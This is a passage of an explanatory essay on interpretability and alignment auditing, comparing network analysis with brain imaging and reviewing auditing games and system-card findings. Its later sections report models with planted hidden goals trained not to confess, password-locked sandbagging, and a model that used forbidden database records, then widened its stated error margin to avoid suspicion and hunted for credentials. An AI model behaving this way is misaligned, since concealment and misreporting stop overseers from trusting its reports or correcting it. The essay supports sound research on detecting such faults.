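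Nanda, once a prominent advocate of full reverse engineering, has also changed his mind. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda presented his team's new direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

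The team's reasons are mostly practical. The error left by sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away, self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and networks designed to be readable are too expensive to compete with leading models. The team also regrets spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations, because nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more from tests on actual tasks. Since powerful AI might arrive within two to five years, the team particularly values work that would be useful by then.

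The team still says full reverse engineering might succeed with time and investment, and calls it one bet among several. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise treats ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as separate research orientations with different trade-offs. Critics of the pragmatic approach worry about what it would neglect. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay, describes pure mechanistic interpretability as a slow bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, which makes it hard to defend by its results on a chosen task.

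Lindsey and colleagues make a similar case for exploring a network with few assumptions. A probe can test a guess with little effort, but someone has to think of the guess, and this may become harder as models grow more capable. They found, for example, that Claude plans its rhymes, when they had expected it to improvise. The DeepMind team accepts part of this argument, since it still recommends sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for.

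Some groups are still pursuing a fuller account. Anthropic is improving its tracing methods, OpenAI has trained sparse models to make their circuits easier to read, and Cammarata at Goodfire argues that ordinary neurons are more readable than most researchers believed. For developers who must soon decide whether to release a model, the evidence so far favours Nanda's approach, but that approach cannot rule out dangers in the unexamined part of the network. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their own method would miss an important safety problem, so a search that finds nothing should reduce suspicion only slightly.

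## Reading without an anatomical map or a healthy norm

A radiologist reading a brain scan already knows what each part of the brain usually does and how it looks in a healthy person. Interpretability researchers have much less of this background knowledge, so they have to work out what each activation is for and whether it is normal.

### What a scan reader already knows

Much of what doctors know about what different parts of the brain do came from studying injuries. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who seemed to understand speech but could say little except "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke linked damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, to speech that was fluent but made little sense. Neurologists have been adding cases ever since, so a doctor who sees a bleed in one of these places can often predict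 the patient's difficulties before they meet.

Atlases organise this knowledge by location. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map divided the cortex into numbered areas by how their cells are arranged, and neuroscientists still use his numbers. Software stretches each person's scan to fit a standard brain, so one set of coordinates applies to everyone. This works because human brains share landmarks, such as the groove between the strip of cortex that controls movement and the strip that registers touch.

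The fit is poorer for abilities such as language, because the regions involved vary in position from person to person. Neuroscientists find them with a localiser, a pair of tasks that differ mainly in the ability of interest. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives the example of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. Volunteers read some stories in which a person holds a false belief and others in which a picture contains false information. Both kinds involve something untrue, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. The region that responds more to those stories is also activated by economic games and stories about moral intent, which is further evidence that it is involved in theory of mind.

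Language areas are especially well studied. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) describes a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to language whether people hear it or read it. People with damage confined to these areas have serious trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others are thinking, as *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) notes.

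Doctors also know what healthy brains look like at different ages. The fluid-filled spaces inside the brain grow with age, so a size that would be worrying at 30 may be ordinary at 80. Without healthy scans for comparison, a radiologist could measure those spaces accurately and still not know whether the patient was ill.

### Swapping two neurons

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show why the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary:

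h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂)

output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

For inputs of 3 and 1, the neurons' activations are 5 and 1, and the output is 15 − 2 = 13. Now suppose a researcher swaps the two neurons, along with all their connections:

h₁ = max(0, −x₁ + 4x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

output = −2h₁ + 3h₂

The activations are now 1 and 5, and the output is −2 + 15 = 13. The two networks give the same output for every input because they add the same two products in a different order, but "neuron 1" has a different role in each.

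The n neurons in a layer can be arranged in n! equivalent orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). For one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, with 28,672 neurons, that number has more than 115,000 digits. Training starts from random weights, which largely determine what each neuron ends up doing. An atlas of neuron positions from one training run would therefore be useless for the next.

Position is informative in a brain for physical reasons. Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so neurons that work together tend to be close together. Similar genes also guide the growth of everyone's brain. In an artificial neural network, a connection between the first neuron in one layer and the last neuron in the next uses no more resources than any other.

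Researchers can train a network to have a spatial layout. Neil Rathi and colleagues did this in *TopoLM* (2025) by placing a language model's units on a grid and penalizing nearby units during training for responding too differently. The units formed clusters that responded to related kinds of text, somewhat like the clusters in the brain's language areas. This makes one model easier to survey, but a second training run could put the same cluster elsewhere on the grid.

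Depth is a rough exception to the rule that position means nothing. The order of layers matters because each one works on the output of the layer before. Early layers tend to deal with individual tokens and short phrases, middle layers with broader concepts, and the last few with choosing the next token. The unspoken "spider", for example, appeared in Claude's middle layers. But depth is a very coarse map, since a single layer can contain thousands of neurons with unrelated functions.

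### Parts that recur in different networks

Networks trained separately often develop similar parts, though in different places. Image networks commonly have detectors for edges and curves in their early layers. Many language models have induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat whatever followed it, as in the Aunt Sally example. To find one in an unfamiliar model, researchers run a test much like a localiser, feeding in a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

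Researchers can catalogue the parts that recur across networks, but the catalogue won't show where to find them in a given network. It is less clear how much of a network such a catalogue could cover. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting values. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and checked every pair of neurons for activations that rose and fell together. Only 1 to 5% of neurons, or roughly 30 to 150 in a layer of 3,072, had a consistent match in the other models.

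The matching neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a small number of families. Some switched off attention heads, and others made the model more or less certain about the next token. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early in training and mostly keep their matches afterwards. Removing them changed the models' predictions, whereas removing all the other neurons changed little. This is surprising because the others are the great majority, and researchers should repeat the test on larger models before relying on the result.

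Two networks can have much in common even when few of their neurons match. Because of superposition, they can represent the same feature along different combinations of neurons, which a comparison of single neurons would miss. The GPT-2 results are also old by the field's standards, but they do show that a label for a neuron in one model seldom transfers to a neuron in another.

### Localisers for language models

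AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the neuroscientists' language localiser on 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They recorded each layer's output, which is a list of numbers, and treated each entry in the list as a unit. One version of Llama has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, giving 131,072 units.

For each unit, the researchers measured how reliably its activations differed between sentences and made-up words:

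t = (average for sentences − average for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, and both s values are 0.5. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by 0.046 gives a t of about 8.8, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The units with the highest t values became the model's "language network".

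The researchers then ablated 1% of the units and asked the models to continue "The quick brown fox". Without its language units, one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With the same number of random units removed instead, the model still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". On standard language tests in ten models, removing 0.125% of units (164 in the Llama example) lowered scores by about 0.8 standard deviations for language units and 0.1 for random units.

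The selected units also responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled words, and more to natural language than to equations or computer code, as the human language areas do. This is good evidence that a brain localiser can find units that matter for language. But random units are a fairly weak control, because every later layer takes these lists as input, and removing a few unusually active entries might do a lot of damage whatever they represent. A stricter test would compare removing the language units with removing equally active units that don't respond more strongly to sentences.

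Localisers for other abilities have done worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for demanding reasoning in three of the ten models and for theory of mind in four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, with 11 language models and five that also process images. They compared the effects of removing the most active 1% of units, random units and the least active 1%. Removing the most active units did no significant extra damage on any test. On one set of maths problems, removing the least active units did the most damage.

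The maths localiser even picked out units that mattered more for theory of mind than the units the theory-of-mind localiser selected. One likely cause is the small number of examples. The theory-of-mind localiser used ten stories of each kind, and a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B has 655,360 units of this type, so many would respond differently to the two kinds of story by chance. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using broader sets of stories and problems. Another possibility is that language models have no separate set of units for these abilities, in which case a better localiser wouldn't find one.

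### Finding a fact and editing it

Neurosurgeons use functional maps to decide where to cut, and a map of a network might similarly show where to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find where GPT models store facts. After they disrupted a model's recall of a fact, restoring the activations in certain middle layers did the most to bring it back. They then edited the weights in those layers and could, for example, make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

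Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, that the change has to be made there, or that no other place would be better. When they edited facts at different layers, the patching results didn't help them choose the best one. They could overwrite a fact at layers where patching had shown no sign of it. In one variant of the task, the patching results did help predict success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

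Patching and editing test different things. Patching shows where information about the Eiffel Tower passes through the network on its way to the answer, while an edit can succeed at any point on that route where it can override the information. Similarly, surgeons can reduce some severe seizures by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, although the seizures start elsewhere.

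*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) makes the objection more general. In one case it describes, optimised edits at randomly chosen places changed a model's behaviour about as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of location unless researchers also try equally well-optimised edits elsewhere. Localisation is still useful because explaining an answer requires knowing which parts produced it, but a good explanation may not indicate the best way to correct the model's behaviour.

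### What a positive result means

Diagnosis requires a norm as well as a map. Suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of sound ones (its specificity). If 1% of models are dangerous, testing 10,000 would give these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 585 flagged models, only 90 are dangerous, so a positive result is right about 15% of the time. In general,

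chance that a flagged model is dangerous = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This figure depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows for AI models. If 20% of models were dangerous, a positive result would be right 82% of the time. If prevalence stayed at 1% but the test cleared only 80% of sound models, the figure would fall to 4%.

Doctors estimate specificity by testing people known to be healthy, but nobody has a collection of advanced models known to have no hidden faults. Leading models are also few and differ in size, design and training, so one developer's latest model can't serve as a norm for another's. A monitor that checks millions of conversations has more data, but serious misconduct is presumably rare in them, which makes false alarms a bigger problem.

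The same arithmetic limits what neuroscientists can conclude from an active brain region. Russell Poldrack showed this in a 2006 paper on reverse inference, which means inferring a person's mental process from activity in a brain region. He searched a database of brain-imaging results for activity in Broca's area, a region in the frontal lobe, and found it in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8%).

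If language and other tasks are equally likely beforehand, activity in Broca's area raises the probability of language from 50% to about 69% (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), calculated with unrounded rates). That is useful evidence but far from proof. In the database, where language was less common than other tasks, only 166 of the 365 comparisons with activity in the region involved language.

Researchers make a reverse inference when they see that a "deception" feature is active and conclude that the model is deceiving someone. The feature might also be active when the model reads about a fraud or writes a spy story. To judge the evidence, researchers need to know how often the feature is active when the model is deceiving someone and how often it is active when the model isn't, and they can't get either number from the feature's label, however plausible it is.

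### An audit with a planted fault

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of known cases by planting faults in models. The best-known example is the Anthropic "auditing game" that Amodei cited, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025.

Like the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, this model had a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in its scoring. It had learned about these biases from documents, and further training taught it not to admit the goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the goal. These teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth team had only the access of an ordinary customer.

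Four teams are too few to measure how much each method helped, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, from July 2025, describes AI agents that can repeat the game any number of times. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were crucial to success.

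Those percentages may overstate how well the agents would do on a new problem, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing them. The game is still evidence that internal access can reveal a goal that a model conceals in conversation.

### Fifty-six faulty models

AuditBench broadens the test to 14 faults, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and invented citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each fault in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, which produced 56 models. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the fault, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess by showing it evasive answers, and they also penalised some models for confessing.

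An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary conversation and usually one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses about the fault and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
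| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts, and without that help the same techniques were no better than conversation alone. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

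Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models whose fault came from documents and whose training against confession was milder. One of these models was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered the bias once in 16 attempts through conversation and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which had revealed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But on models that had learned through penalties not to confess, agents did slightly worse on average with interpretability tools than without them.

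This may explain why interpretability did so well in Anthropic's earlier game, where the model had also learned from documents. Text that describes a fault in plain words probably leaves features that are easy to label. Agents also often failed to use good evidence. For a model that faked solutions to programming problems by copying in the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault. A more capable agent might have connected those features to the fault.

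Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses, so the benchmark measures something like sensitivity and can't measure specificity. For example, an auditor that suspected every model of flattery would identify all the flattering ones, with no penalty for being wrong about the rest.

### Healthy models among the faulty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from the UK's AI Security Institute about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared three models that performed normally and two sandbaggers, which did badly unless the prompt contained a password. The team could also give models harmless odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

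The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply lie-detecting probes to the activations. They caught one of the two sandbaggers (a sensitivity of 1/2) and wrongly accused all three sound models (a specificity of 0/3).

The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts. They correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust them. Nobody had established what readings to expect from a sound model with strange habits.

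In a second round, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, and the auditors found the one they had missed. But this training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been. The auditors still misclassified three of the five.

Five models and one team of auditors are too few to establish an error rate, and the opposing team designed the models to be confusing. The result is still a useful warning about audits that include only faulty models, because the auditors' worst errors were false accusations.

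### Interpretability in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internals. Much of that section concerns earlier versions, some of which behaved worse than the one Anthropic released.

During training, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups. This filtering addresses the problem Poldrack described.

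It is also necessary because false alarms add up over many features, as they did over the dead salmon's voxels. If researchers monitored 50 unrelated features, about 40% of transcripts like those in the reference set would exceed the cut-off for at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The reference set shows what is usual, which may differ from what is safe.

Some of the flagged episodes involved real misconduct. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another episode, a guilt feature was active when the model emptied files it had been asked to delete. This was a valid solution, because a bug had left the model without a deletion tool. Anthropic was still concerned that training on the episode might teach a model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

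In a more serious case, the model was not supposed to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer, which it submitted. It also widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active during the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This suggests the model found the answer by accident and then chose to use it. The internal evidence was more useful for judging intent than for detecting the deception. A careful reader could have detected the deception without interpretability tools, because the model had written openly about making the margin look plausible.

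A feature's label can also be a poor guide to its effect. In a session where the model had been searching for login credentials, Anthropic steered it with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to continue, and suppressing it made the model carry on with the task by ordinary means, so both changes reduced the searching. Someone who knew only that the feature was active during misconduct might have expected strengthening it to make the misconduct worse.

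Internal evidence added the most information about whether the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic turned the model's activations into English descriptions and found signs of suspicion in 7.6% of its turns in behavioural audits, mostly where its output had not mentioned a test. A further 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, the company examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's ordinary coding sessions and found such signs in seven, or 0.3%.

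That control is a rare example of a norm. If the method's false-alarm rate were the same in both settings, only about one in 25 of the suspicious turns in the audits would be false alarms. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real conversations with more at stake, and a separate probe for suspicion agreed only weakly with the descriptions. There is good evidence that the model sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it, but the 7.6% is a rough estimate.

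Later summaries make stronger claims. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says its analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. For the hunt for credentials, the earlier Mythos Preview card reported signs that the model represented its actions as risky, but no clear evidence that it knew they were explicitly wrong.

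An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that some of the verdicts on the model are more confident than the methods justify. It says the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It also says the AI systems evaluating the model come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

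### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

A doctor without a suitable norm can compare a patient's new scan with an old one. Developers can do this more thoroughly, because they can keep every version of a model and give each one identical inputs. Anthropic took transcripts in which Mythos Preview had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misconduct, and had both the finished model and the base model continue them. The base model had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant.

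The finished model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the base model, but deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. Many of the unwanted behaviours were already present in the base model, so it was not a healthy baseline. The base model was also given transcripts that the finished model had begun, which may have encouraged it to continue in the same way.

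Anthropic had difficulty tracing the changes in behaviour to particular features, partly because a feature's effect could change during training. A plain text search of the training data sometimes worked better, finding examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. A developer with access to the data may find the cause of a fault more easily there than in the activations.

### Planted and natural faults

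Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because planting a fault usually takes only brief training on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely and be harder to find.

Natural faults could be easier to detect in other ways. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to do badly, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that hid an ability without being directly trained to might write down its plan, as Mythos Preview did when it adjusted its margin of error. But such a model might also adapt its strategy to resist the auditors, which a password-locked model can't do.

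AuditBench provides the clearest evidence that the way a fault is planted affects how often agents find it. Averaged over all the tools, agents found the fault in 51.3% of attempts when it was planted with documents and the training against confession was milder, but in only 22.2% when it was planted with demonstrations and the training penalised confessions. The 14 faults and the base model were the same in both cases, so we can't assume that a success rate for planted faults applies to natural ones.

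Doctors check diagnoses against the results of later biopsies, operations and autopsies. Developers could similarly record an audit's conclusions before a model's release and compare them with the faults that users and staff discover afterwards. A single model would provide only a few cases, but records from several companies over several years could give auditors their first error rates for faults that nobody planted.
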